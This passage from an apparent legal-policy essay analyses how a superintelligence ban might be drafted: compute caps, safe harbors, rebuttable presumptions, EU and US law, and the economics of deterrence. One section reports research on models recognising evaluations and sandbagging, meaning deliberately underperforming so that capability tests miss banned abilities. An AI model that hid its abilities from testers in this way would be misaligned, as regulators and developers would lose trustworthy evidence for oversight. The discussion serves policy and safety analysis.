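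It could also miss a company that doesn't care whether it builds a superintelligence. After the tests, Company D might use its model to develop a successor simply to cut costs, knowing that the successor could be much more capable. A legislature could cover this case by making it a separate crime to knowingly take a substantial step toward superintelligence, whatever the purpose. But nobody knows exactly which steps lead there, and much ordinary AI research might count, so the statute would need to name the step, for example "using a model that can automate AI research to develop a more capable model".

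The third option is to ban possession of precursor capabilities, as the Sanders–Casar bill does. A prosecutor then has to prove that the company had a model with those capabilities, and any mental element the offense requires, but not that the company was working toward superintelligence.

The table applies each offense to Company D, assuming that it set out to make a programming assistant and had no warning during training.

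| Prohibited act | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| Building a superintelligence | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Attempting to build one | Not guilty | Guilty if it adopts that purpose and takes a substantial step |
| Knowingly using the model to develop a more capable one | Not guilty | Guilty if it does so |
| Possessing a precursor capability, no fault required | In breach | In breach until it gives up the model |
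| Knowingly possessing a precursor capability | Not guilty | Guilty if it keeps the model beyond any time the law allows |

Possession is the easiest of these acts to prove, but a ban on it can prohibit a lot of useful technology. A model that does AI research may also be good at designing drugs or finding software bugs. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by putting chemicals with substantial peaceful uses on separate schedules with looser controls. A legislature could likewise require a license for some precursor capabilities and ban only those that bring superintelligence much closer.

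A knowledge requirement seems right for imprisonment, because without one, engineers who had taken every reasonable precaution could go to prison over an unexpected test result. The regulator could still take control of the model, as it could under a safe harbor limited to penalties and damages.

### The duty to stop

A ban on knowing possession would put Company D in violation as soon as it read its results, even though it can't undo the training and needs some time to deal with the model. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who didn't knowingly obtain an object is responsible for possessing it only if they were aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it. This rule doesn't quite fit Company D, which was always aware that it had a model. An AI statute could adapt the rule by counting that period from when the company learns what the model can do.

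The statute should also say what the company has to do in that time. Criminal law usually punishes people for failing to act only if they had a legal duty to act, so expecting developers to behave responsibly isn't enough. The stop-and-report condition in the safe harbor clause would work here too, as a duty backed by penalties. The company should also keep the test records and wait for instructions before deleting anything, so that officials can check the results and make sure no copies survive.

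Those copies include backups and intermediate versions. If a version saved three-quarters of the way through training can also do most of the company's research, locking away only the final model accomplishes very little.

The company also still has its training data and code, so it could delete every copy of the model and train another in about eleven weeks with the same 3,000 chips. The second run would again use 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the cap, but the engineers would now know what they were likely to get, and the company could no longer claim that the result was a surprise. A duty to stop should therefore cover repeating the run as well as using the model.

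The Model Penal Code's rules on attempt give developers some reason to stop. A person who has taken a substantial step toward a crime has a defense if they completely and voluntarily abandon the effort. If Company D's directors had planned to build a superintelligence but cancelled the project when they saw how well the model did research, they could use this defense against a charge of attempt. They would lose it if they stopped only because they had heard inspectors were coming, or if they meant to start again once the inspectors had left.

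## Rebuttable presumption: staying under the limit shifts the burden of proof

A safe harbor makes Company D's compute figure decisive, and outcome liability treats it as one piece of evidence among others. A rebuttable presumption gives the figure a weight somewhere in between. A drafter could write:

> A court or agency must presume that a model is not a prohibited system if its developer used no more than 10^25 FLOP across all phases of training. The government may rebut this presumption with clear and convincing evidence that the model has a banned or precursor capability.

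"Clear and convincing" is a standard of proof between "more likely than not" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". American courts require it before ending a parent's rights to a child, for example.

Once Company D proves that it used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the government has to rebut the presumption with evidence about the model. The company's own final tests would probably be enough, so the presumption is unlikely to protect Company D. It matters more to a developer whose test results are ambiguous or whose accusers have only a suspicion.

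### Producing evidence and persuading the court

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. A party with the *burden of producing evidence* must offer enough for a reasonable jury to find in its favor, or the judge will decide the point against it. A party with the *burden of persuasion* loses the point if the jury hears all the evidence and can't decide.

A presumption links a proven fact to a presumed one. Suppose a landlord has to show that a tenant received a notice. She proves that she mailed it with the right address and postage, and the law presumes that it arrived. If the tenant offers no evidence, the judge treats the notice as received. If he testifies that the letter never came, the jury decides whether to believe him.

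Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence. The tenant must offer some evidence that the letter didn't arrive, but the landlord still has to persuade the jury that it did. On one common reading, called the "bursting bubble" theory, the presumption disappears as soon as the tenant testifies. A rival theory would make the tenant persuade the jury. States have their own rules. Under the Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Evidence*, the burden of persuasion doesn't move, but the presumption continues to have effect after contrary evidence comes in.

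The evidence textbook section *§ 5.10. Key Points* explains that "conclusive" presumptions, which allow no contrary evidence, are really substantive rules of law. If the clause above left out its second sentence and made the presumption conclusive, it would in effect be a safe harbor.

### What the presumption adds in each kind of case

Telling the jury to presume that the model is lawful adds almost nothing in a criminal case, because the prosecutor already has to prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt. If the offense is knowingly possessing a model that can automate AI research, the prosecutor must prove that the model can do this and that Company D knew it, whether or not the company stayed under the cap.

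A legislature can still make the presumption matter there by requiring a particular kind of evidence. For a treason conviction, the United States Constitution requires a confession in open court or two witnesses to the same act. A superintelligence statute could require two independent tests of any model trained under the cap. It could also limit who may bring a case. For example, it could allow only the Attorney General to prosecute a compliant developer, and only after the regulator has found enough evidence to rebut the presumption. A local prosecutor then couldn't charge Company D's engineers on the basis of a newspaper story.

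If the government brings a civil suit for an order to destroy the model, it ordinarily has to produce evidence and persuade the court anyway. Under Rule 301, a presumption in Company D's favor would give the government a burden it already has. A clause saying only that the model "is presumed lawful" would therefore help the company very little in federal court. But a federal statute can override Rule 301, so Congress could require clear and convincing evidence, as the clause above does.

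The presumption can make the most difference in licensing, because an applicant usually has to show that it qualifies. Suppose Company D needs a license to keep its model and must show that the model can't automate AI research. Two laboratories reach opposite conclusions, and the official finds their reports equally convincing. Without a presumption, the company loses because it has the burden of persuasion. If the presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence, the agency can meet that burden with the unfavorable report, and the company still loses. The company wins only if the statute also shifts the burden of persuasion to the agency.

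| Proceeding | Usual position without a presumption | What a presumption for compliant developers can add |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | The prosecutor proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt | A required type of evidence, or a limit on who may prosecute |
| Civil suit by the government | The government proves its claim more likely than not | A higher standard of proof |
| License application | The developer proves that it qualifies | A duty on the agency to produce contrary evidence, and to persuade if the statute requires it |

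### Below the cap and above the cap

Company D wants a presumption that models trained below the cap are lawful. A legislature might instead presume that models trained above the cap are unlawful under the ban. A rival that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP has already broken the cap. Under the second presumption, the law would also assume that the rival had probably approached superintelligence, which could turn a fine for an oversized run into a much heavier penalty.

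A law can include either presumption without the other. If it presumes only that models over the limit are dangerous, Company D has no presumption in its favor and the ordinary burdens of proof apply.

Some evidence supports the upper presumption, since exceeding a cap remains informative about capability for longer than staying under it does. But this presumption works against the defendant, which causes constitutional problems in a criminal case.

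In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the defendant admitted killing a woman but denied that he had done so purposely or knowingly. The judge told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because jurors could have thought they had to find intent, or that the defendant had to disprove it. Either reading would have relieved the state of its duty to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge therefore couldn't tell a jury to presume that the rival meant to build a superintelligence because its training run was large.

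American courts let a judge tell jurors that they *may* infer one fact from another if the inference is more likely than not to be right. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 systems, 95 of the 185 above the cap (51 percent) approached superintelligence. After methods improved, the figure was 50 of 140 (36 percent). On those numbers alone, when the law passed, a jury could infer from the size of a run that a system approached superintelligence, but not after a few years of progress.

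European human rights law is more flexible. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), a man at a Paris airport collected a trunk that turned out to contain cannabis, and French customs law presumed him responsible for smuggling because he possessed it. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation and held that states may use presumptions against an accused person within reasonable limits, which depend on what is at stake and on whether the person can still defend himself. The French courts had looked at the evidence and left room for a defense that the events were unavoidable.

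Salabiaku was fined for a customs offense, and a court would presumably give a state less room to rely on a presumption where the penalty was 20 years in prison. An upper presumption would be more likely to survive a challenge in Europe if the rival could rebut it by handing over its model for testing.

Neither case stops a legislature from presuming that models below the cap are lawful, since that presumption helps the accused.

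### The European presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act already uses a compute presumption, though it leads to safety duties rather than a ban. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP falls into the stricter "systemic risk" category unless its provider can show that it doesn't belong there.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If those arguments don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

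This presumption shifts the burden of persuasion, which Rule 301 does not. A provider might spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on an inefficient model that performs far below the best ones. Under Rule 301, credible test results showing the poor performance would meet the provider's burden, and the other side would still have to prove its case. Article 52 requires the provider to persuade the Commission, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the model stays under the stricter rules.

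Company D's model is below the line, so the Act makes no presumption about it. The European Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model under the criteria in Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, these criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the number of registered users. Company D's model has no outside users, but the Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive, and a model that does most of a company's research may be highly autonomous and use tools extensively. After a designation, the company would have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment and give new reasons for it.

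The procedure might not apply to Company D while it uses the model only internally. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Company D could argue that this exclusion covers a model used only to help build its successor. The exclusion is understandable in a law about safe products, but a superintelligence ban would have to cover internal models explicitly.

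The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a compute threshold that a model's capabilities can override in either direction. They treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech doesn't qualify, because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. A model below 10^23 FLOP still qualifies if, exceptionally, it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

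A legislature could copy this design for a superintelligence ban, but the stakes would be much higher. If the Commission wrongly classifies a harmless model as general-purpose, the provider has to write unnecessary documentation. A wrong classification under the ban could send an engineer to prison or leave a dangerous model running.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 amendments to the AI Act left the European procedure in place. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no change to Article 52, and *The EU AI Act* (2026), a September review by the law firm Slaughter and May, shows the 10^25 figure still in force.

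The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and has been under pressure to do so. MLex, a regulatory news service, reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later it still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

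A higher threshold would spare the Commission from examining ordinary commercial models, but it would do nothing about dangerous models below the threshold. Slaughter and May point to distillation as one source of such models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model doesn't count toward the "student" model's total. Company D could therefore distill a model from one that took 10^26 FLOP to train and still report 8 × 10^24. If a compute cap used the same counting rule, the student would be presumed lawful even though much of its ability came from a training run ten times the size of the cap.

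The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. It can request access to a model to evaluate it and, in serious cases, fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or have the model withdrawn (European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties.

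There seems to be no public case yet of a provider successfully rebutting the presumption, or of the Commission designating a model below the threshold. Providers submit their arguments to the Commission privately, so some may have tried. Until a case becomes public, nobody outside the Commission can say how much evidence a rebuttal takes, so the European rule is more useful for drafting a similar presumption than for predicting its results.

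### Texas lets plaintiffs challenge the standard itself

Texas has a presumption that favors manufacturers that comply with a standard, as Company D would like. Under section 82.008 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code, a manufacturer is presumed not liable for an injury if its product complied with a mandatory federal safety standard. The standard must have applied to the product when the manufacturer made it and governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm.

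That last condition defeated a car maker in *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014). A driver died in a collision in which her airbag didn't inflate, and her family blamed a faulty electrical connector. Kia's car had complied with the federal crash-protection standard, but the Texas Supreme Court held that the standard didn't govern the risk of a connector failing, so the presumption didn't apply. (The court ordered a new trial for a different reason.)

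A court could likewise hold that a compute cap did not cover the risk from small models trained with better methods. Company D would then lose the presumption without anyone having to rebut it. Drafters who want to avoid that dispute should state which risks the cap covers.

If the presumption applies, a Texas plaintiff can rebut it by showing either that the federal standard was inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information relevant to the government's decision that the standard was adequate.

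Applied to compute, the first of these would let the government challenge the cap itself. The government might show that methods had become 36 times as efficient since the legislature chose 10^25, so that dangerous models could now be trained under the cap. This is a sensible way to keep an outdated cap from shielding new models, but it makes planning hard for developers. Even if Company D counts its operations correctly, it can't be sure that a court will still accept 10^25 as the right limit.

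The ground based on withheld information fits AI developers better. Suppose Company D secretly found a training method six times as efficient as the published ones, then told a legislative committee that no model under 10^25 FLOP could automate research. Company D helped create the gap in the law and shouldn't benefit from it. The Texas provision also avoids a weakness of Michigan's old fraud exception for drugs, because fraud is only one of two ways to rebut the presumption, and a plaintiff who can't prove it can still challenge the standard.

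A superintelligence statute could adapt both grounds to proceedings against a model that hasn't hurt anyone.

### California and Congress stop short of a presumption

California came close to giving AI developers a presumption of this kind. An earlier version of Senate Bill 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, though the plaintiff could have rebutted this, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

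Legislators removed the presumption before Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can show the audit to the jury, which decides how much weight to give it. The law doesn't require developers to have an audit, and failing to meet one of its standards doesn't by itself create liability. Sen. McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, describes the system as voluntary.

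The change may matter less than it appears, because a plaintiff who claims negligence has to prove it anyway. A presumption of reasonable care would mostly have added a helpful jury instruction. Certification would also have been better evidence for a developer than a compute figure, because the certifying body would have considered the model's risks. If California's legislators weren't willing to presume care from a certificate, it is hard to see why they would presume safety from a compute figure.

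*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, summarizes a draft federal bill under which licensed organizations would audit large AI developers. Those organizations would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. The summary lists no rebuttable presumption for the developers themselves, and the draft would leave common law remedies, such as negligence claims, in place.

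### What could rebut the presumption for Company D

The answer depends on what the law presumes. The clause at the start of this section presumes that the model isn't a prohibited system. A different clause might presume, for example, that the developer took reasonable care or didn't expect a dangerous result. Evidence that rebuts one of these presumptions may not help rebut the other.

**Capability tests** provide evidence about the model. Suppose Company D gave its model 40 projects drawn at random from its own recent research, each of which had taken a researcher several days, and the model completed 31 of them as well as the researchers had. Suppose too that the statute prohibits a model that can do more than half of such work. If the projects are representative and the regulator starts with no view about the success rate, the probability that the true rate is above half is more than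 99.9 percent, which should rebut the presumption under any standard of proof.

If the model had completed only 24 of the 40, the same calculation would give about 89 percent. That easily meets a "more likely than not" standard and probably meets "clear and convincing evidence", but many jurors would consider the remaining 11 percent a reasonable doubt. Courts don't attach exact percentages to these standards. The calculation also accounts only for luck in the choice of projects, not for the possibility that the graders were too generous or that the model had already seen the answers.

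A federal judge would also have to decide whether to admit the results. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges have asked whether an expert's method has been tested and reviewed, how often it goes wrong and whether other experts accept it. A new test of research ability, written for one investigation, might do badly on all of these. Company D's own report would be easier to admit, since a party's own statements are generally admissible against it. This gives the government a reason to prefer the company's tests and legislators another reason to require them.

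**Internal forecasts** are mainly evidence of what the developer expected. A memo predicting that a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would produce an automated researcher would rebut a presumption that the result surprised the managers. It is only weak evidence of what the model can do, because forecasts are often wrong.

Such documents may become more common. A group of companies that signed the European code of practice has discussed requiring providers to estimate when their systems will exceed the highest risk tier their models have reached so far (Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*). If Company D had to file a forecast before training, the government could compare it with the final test results. An honest forecast that proved too low would support the company's claim that the results surprised it.

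**Use of the model in the company's own research** can be evidence of both what the model could do and what the managers knew. Suppose that, according to the logs, in the month after the final tests the model designed and ran 70 percent of the experiments that went into Company D's next training run. A company doesn't usually hand over most of its research to a system that can't do it. The managers clearly knew what the model could do by the end of that month at the latest.

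Usage can still mislead the regulator. A manager might let the model run hundreds of trivial experiments, or claim that it leads the company's research because investors like to hear it. The regulator should look at how much of the model's work people had to correct, and how fast research went compared with earlier months. Those records are less convenient than a test score, but they show what the model did when the company needed real results.

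### When models recognize tests or underperform

A high score on a well-designed test is strong evidence that a model has an ability, as long as the model didn't get the answers some other way. A low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing. The testers may have given the model poor instructions or too little time, or the model may have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

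Some models can tell when people are testing them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each at random, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for humans. The study didn't show that models use this ability to hide what they can do, but a model needs some way to recognize tests before it can behave differently in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that, over the previous year, it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in tests.

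Hidden ability is also hard for testers to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues, working with the UK AI Security Institute, had one team train five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Prompting the models differently often failed to bring out the missing ability. A little extra training, even on a single correct demonstration of the task, worked much better, but it sometimes also improved the models that weren't underperforming.

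Researchers had trained these models to underperform, so the experiment doesn't measure how often sandbagging happens by itself, but it does show that a court shouldn't treat a low score as proof of inability. If Company D's model fails a research test and then passes after extra training on one demonstration, someone has to decide whether, legally, it had the precursor capability all along. That question would matter much less under a statute that covers models which "can easily be modified" to show a banned ability, as the first summary of the Sanders–Casar bill did.

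How much these weaknesses matter depends on what the law presumes. If large models are presumed unlawful, the rival with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has to clear itself with low scores, which are less trustworthy than high ones, so it has too little credible evidence of safety. If small models are presumed lawful, the government has to rely on high scores. These are better evidence, but a dangerous model under the cap may underperform and never produce one, in which case it may stay presumed lawful.

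The drafter can reduce the second risk by adding a condition:

> The presumption does not apply if the developer refuses to let the regulator test the model, train copies of it for testing, or read the records of how the developer has used it.

If Company D refused, it would lose the presumption, but the refusal wouldn't make it guilty of anything. A prosecutor would still have to prove the whole case beyond a reasonable doubt, so the condition shouldn't raise the problem in *Sandstrom*. Losing the presumption would matter much more to a license applicant, because it would again have to persuade the agency that its model is safe.

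## What each rule leads developers to do

Company D learned what its model could do only after training had ended. When a developer gets a warning during training, the legal rule affects whether it stops or continues. Suppose Company E, a much larger firm, is halfway through a run that will stay under the cap. An intermediate version has started to solve research problems, and the managers expect the finished model to have a forbidden capability.

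All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Finishing the model is worth $2 billion to Company E. If the government discovers the project and proves its case, the sanction is $20 billion. The chance of discovery is 30 percent. Before it decides, the company can calculate

expected sanction = chance of detection × chance of proof × sanction

Suppose that under outcome liability the government proves its case 80 percent of the time once it has found the project. The expected sanction is 0.3 × 0.8 × $20 billion, or $4.8 billion. A rebuttable presumption requires stronger evidence, so suppose the government then succeeds only 40 percent of the time, which halves the expected sanction to $2.4 billion. Under a pure safe harbor the company faces no sanction, because it stayed under the cap.

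| Rule | Chance of proof | Expected sanction | Value of continuing, less expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome liability | 80% | $4.8 billion | −$2.8 billion |
| Rebuttable presumption | 40% | $2.4 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| Safe harbor | 0% | $0 | +$2 billion |

If Company E cares only about expected profit, it stops under outcome liability and under the presumption, and continues under the safe harbor. (A safe harbor that ends when a developer sees an obvious warning would no longer protect it at this point.)

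The presumption only narrowly deters the company. Since the sanction is ten times the gain, the company stops only if its overall chance of punishment is above 10 percent. That chance is 24 percent under outcome liability and 12 percent under the presumption. If detection fell from 30 to 20 percent, outcome liability would still stop the company, but the presumption wouldn't. If finishing the model were worth $5 billion, the company would continue under all three rules. To stop it, the legislature would have to raise the sanction above $20.8 billion under outcome liability or $41.7 billion under the presumption.

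Managers may also stop because they fear prison or the model itself, and the calculation leaves out both fears. A safe harbor removes the legal reason not to build a dangerous model, though it doesn't make anyone build one.

### Developers with less to lose

A company can't pay more than it has, so a $20 billion sanction is a weaker deterrent for a company with less than $20 billion, which is Shavell's point about limited assets. Suppose Company E's assets, including what it would earn from the model, total $5 billion. Its expected sanction is then $1.2 billion under outcome liability and $0.6 billion under the presumption, so continuing pays under every rule. The sanction would deter the company only if its assets exceeded $8.3 billion under outcome liability, or $16.7 billion under the presumption.

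Company D is worth only $1 billion. With the same chances of detection and proof, its expected loss under outcome liability is at most $240 million, and doubling the sanction to $40 billion wouldn't change that. Raising the chance of detection from 30 to 90 percent would triple it to $720 million. For small developers, then, inspections have more effect than the size of the penalty. This will matter more if better training methods let small companies build models that only large ones can afford today.

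Insurance can weaken the incentive further. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside company directors had to pay damages out of their own pockets. Some incentive remains, because an insurer may raise the premium after a claim. Nobody can insure against a prison term, and a defendant with little money can still serve one. But a prosecutor seeking prison usually has to prove knowledge or recklessness, which creates a separate problem with testing.

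### Wrongful findings against harmless developers

Courts and regulators will sometimes find a forbidden capability in a model that doesn't have one. Suppose the developer of a harmless model also has a 30 percent chance of being investigated. Suppose too that investigations of harmless models end in a wrongful finding 10 percent of the time under outcome liability and 2 percent of the time under the presumption. With the same $20 billion sanction, the developer's expected loss is $600 million under outcome liability and $120 million under the presumption. If the model is worth $400 million, the developer would therefore abandon it under outcome liability but build it under the presumption or a safe harbor.

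Small error rates can produce many wrongful findings if most systems are harmless. In the earlier illustration of 1,000 systems, after methods had improved, 50 systems under the cap approached superintelligence and 810 did not. If the law deterred nobody and investigators examined 30 percent of each group, courts would make 12 correct findings and about 24 wrongful ones under outcome liability, and 6 correct findings and about 5 wrongful ones under the presumption. Competent investigators would examine suspicious projects more often than harmless ones, so the real ratio of correct to wrongful findings should be better, but how much better depends on what they know before they start.

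Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence. Suppose Company E could turn its run toward a harmless model worth $2 billion less than the dangerous one. Under outcome liability, the switch would cut its expected sanction from $4.8 billion to $0.6 billion, not to zero, because the company might still be punished by mistake. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) notes that the penalty should therefore depend on the difference between a guilty defendant's chance of punishment and an innocent one's. Those chances are 24 and 3 percent here, so the sanction has to exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.21, or about $9.5 billion, to make the switch worthwhile. Without wrongful findings, about $8.3 billion would be enough.

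A legislature might accept the loss of some $400 million products to prevent a superintelligence. That loss is harder to justify when the aim is to prevent a precursor capability with many peaceful uses.

### When nobody knows exactly where the line is

Company E has had only two options so far. In practice, a developer can also decide how much to spend on safety, which abilities to train for and when to end a run. It often has to make these decisions without knowing how a court will interpret the law. For instance, it may not know how much a model has to help its developers before a court would say it "greatly accelerates" AI research.

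In Calfee and Craswell's paper, whose argument they published in 1986 as *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, a company chooses how much risk to create before it learns the legal limit. If a court later decides that the company exceeded the limit, it pays for the whole harm. If not, it pays nothing. Its expected gain is

P(x) = B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

where x is the amount of risk it creates, B(x) its benefit, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the chance that a court finds it liable.

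Uncertainty means the company may escape liability altogether, so it ignores part of the harm and isn't cautious enough. But extra caution also improves its chance of paying nothing, which can make it too cautious.

Suppose a project's expected harm is $100 million and the chance of liability is 50 percent, so the developer expects to pay $50 million. A $6 million safety measure would reduce the expected harm by $8 million but lower the chance of liability only to 49 percent. The developer's expected payment would fall to 0.49 × $92 million, or about $45.1 million. Because the measure costs more than the $4.9 million it saves the developer, the developer won't take it, even though it would prevent $8 million of expected harm.

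Now suppose the same measure would impress a court much more and reduce the chance of liability to 40 percent. The expected payment would fall by $13.2 million, to $36.8 million. The developer would then be willing to spend $12 million to prevent $8 million of harm, which is too much caution.

Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that if a company expects courts to set the right standard on average, a little uncertainty about the standard makes it too careful and a lot makes it too careless. A small improvement in precautions can take the company from probably liable to probably not liable if it is almost sure what the standard is, but hardly changes its chances if the standard could be almost anything. The company will also be too careless if it expects courts to be much more lenient than they should be, or if further precautions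 are very expensive.

They gave genetic engineering, then a new technology, as their example of great uncertainty and car accidents as their example of little uncertainty. A superintelligence ban seems closer to genetic engineering, at least until courts have decided some cases. If so, vague wording would probably make developers too careless.

A fixed sanction of $20 billion can still produce too much caution. Each added percentage point in the chance of punishment costs Company E an expected $200 million, regardless of how much harm its choice adds. The company would therefore leave out a harmless improvement in programming ability worth $150 million if including it raised the chance of punishment by one point.

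Economists often recommend setting a penalty by dividing the harm by the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell show that for a fixed penalty, this works only when the defendant has two options. When the defendant can choose among many levels of risk, the right fixed penalty is the harm added by the last step up in risk, divided by the amount that step adds to the chance of punishment. If the step adds $50 million of expected harm and raises the chance of punishment by one percentage point, the penalty should be $5 billion.

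A legislature that considers superintelligence intolerable may not mind if developers stay well away from it, but should worry more about the carelessness that great legal uncertainty causes. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law review article, similarly finds that lower uncertainty tends to lead companies to take more compliant positions. It also finds that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, and that a regulator can respond by clarifying the law.

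Companies have their own reason to want clarity. According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), more uncertainty harms firms if larger departures from the law are more likely to lead to enforcement. That condition would probably hold for AI, since a regulator would look hardest at the most capable models.

### Combining a cap with liability

If uncertain liability makes developers too careless, a fixed minimum standard can help. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990; the published version of the 1987 paper) argues that in such cases liability works better with a standard than alone.

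Suppose a developer thinks a court might require any amount of safety spending from zero to $200 million, with every amount equally likely. The ideal amount is $100 million, and a developer that spends this much has a 50 percent chance of being held liable if there is an accident. A regulator now sets a minimum of $50 million. The developer assumes no court will require less than the regulator, so the possible range becomes $50 million to $200 million. Its chance of liability at $100 million rises to 67 percent, so it has a reason to spend more.

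The minimum helps only if the developer would otherwise have taken too little care, and it makes the problem worse if the developer was already too careful. The regulator should normally set the minimum below the ideal level, because liability will lead developers to do more than the minimum requires. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treated the case for combining a minimum with liability as a conjecture and completed the argument.

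A compute cap resembles such a minimum, since every developer has to accept at least that much restraint. By analogy, a legislature that also uses outcome liability could set a higher cap than one that relies on the cap alone. It might choose 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^24, which would allow some harmless models that the lower cap would prohibit. Developers using an amount of compute between the two figures would still have a reason to watch what their models can do, because they could be held liable for the outcomes.

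A safe harbor removes that reason, so the cap alone has to exclude every dangerous model. The 1987 paper assumes that courts don't accept compliance with a safety regulation as a complete defense. Its argument for combining regulation with liability therefore supports outcome liability, and perhaps a presumption, but not a safe harbor.

The theory is also limited by its assumptions that companies can pay for the harm they cause and that regulators enforce the minimum without error. Kolstad and colleagues suggest using regulation alone where lawsuits have no chance of success, perhaps because a harm is so new that nobody knows its effects but people suspect it could be catastrophic. That describes claims for damages caused by a superintelligence fairly well, but it is less true of a penalty for possessing a precursor capability, since the government can impose one before anyone is hurt.

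### The incentive not to test

Suppose outcome liability applies and the government has to prove the company knew what its model could do. Company E's engineers have seen the suspicious intermediate version, and one of them proposes a full test of its research ability. If they run the test, the results will be in the company's files, and the government will have an 80 percent chance of proving the company knew. Suppose the chance falls to 10 percent if they don't run it. Without the test, the expected sanction is 0.3 × 0.1 × $20 billion, or $0.6 billion, and continuing is worth $1.4 billion after that sanction is subtracted.

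Skipping the test has saved the company $4.2 billion in expected sanctions. A court might call this willful blindness, but the managers can make that hard to prove by leaving their suspicions out of their emails.

The incentive exists even without a specific warning. Suppose another developer, with the same gain and sanction, thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its finished model will have a forbidden capability. If it tests, it has an 80 percent chance of finding nothing and earning $2 billion, and a 20 percent chance of having to stop, so testing is worth $1.6 billion on average. If it doesn't test, it always finishes the model and earns the $2 billion, but it has a 20 percent chance of facing the $0.6 billion expected sanction, so not testing is worth $1.88 billion on average. The developer does better by not testing, even if the test is free.

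Now suppose the law doesn't require knowledge. The regulator can run its own tests on the model, so the chance of proof is 80 percent whether or not the developer tested first. A developer that doesn't test can expect $2 billion − 0.2 × $4.8 billion, or $1.04 billion. A developer that tests can expect $1.6 billion, so the developer will choose to test.

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes this difference for accidents in general. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary, strict liability leads companies to acquire the right amount of information about their risks and to take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court considers only how careful the company was or also whether it should have found out more.

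Strict liability gives the right incentive only if a company can afford the sanction. With $1 billion in assets, the developer in the example would expect to lose at most $48 million (0.2 × $0.24 billion) by not testing, so it would still avoid the test.

This makes it harder to decide what the government should have to prove. A knowledge requirement protects an engineer from prison for a result they honestly didn't expect, but it also rewards a company for deliberately staying ignorant. A legislature can reduce the conflict by requiring proof of knowledge for prison sentences but not for fines against the company or orders to take its model out of use.

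Makers of toxic products have faced a similar choice. Wagner's 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* distinguishes questions that science can't answer from uncertainty that ordinary safety research could have prevented. Someone who becomes ill usually has to prove that the product caused the illness. If the manufacturer never studied the product, that evidence may not exist, so the manufacturer benefits from not doing the research. Wagner proposes that courts presume a product caused the illness if its maker failed to do basic testing, and let the maker prove otherwise.

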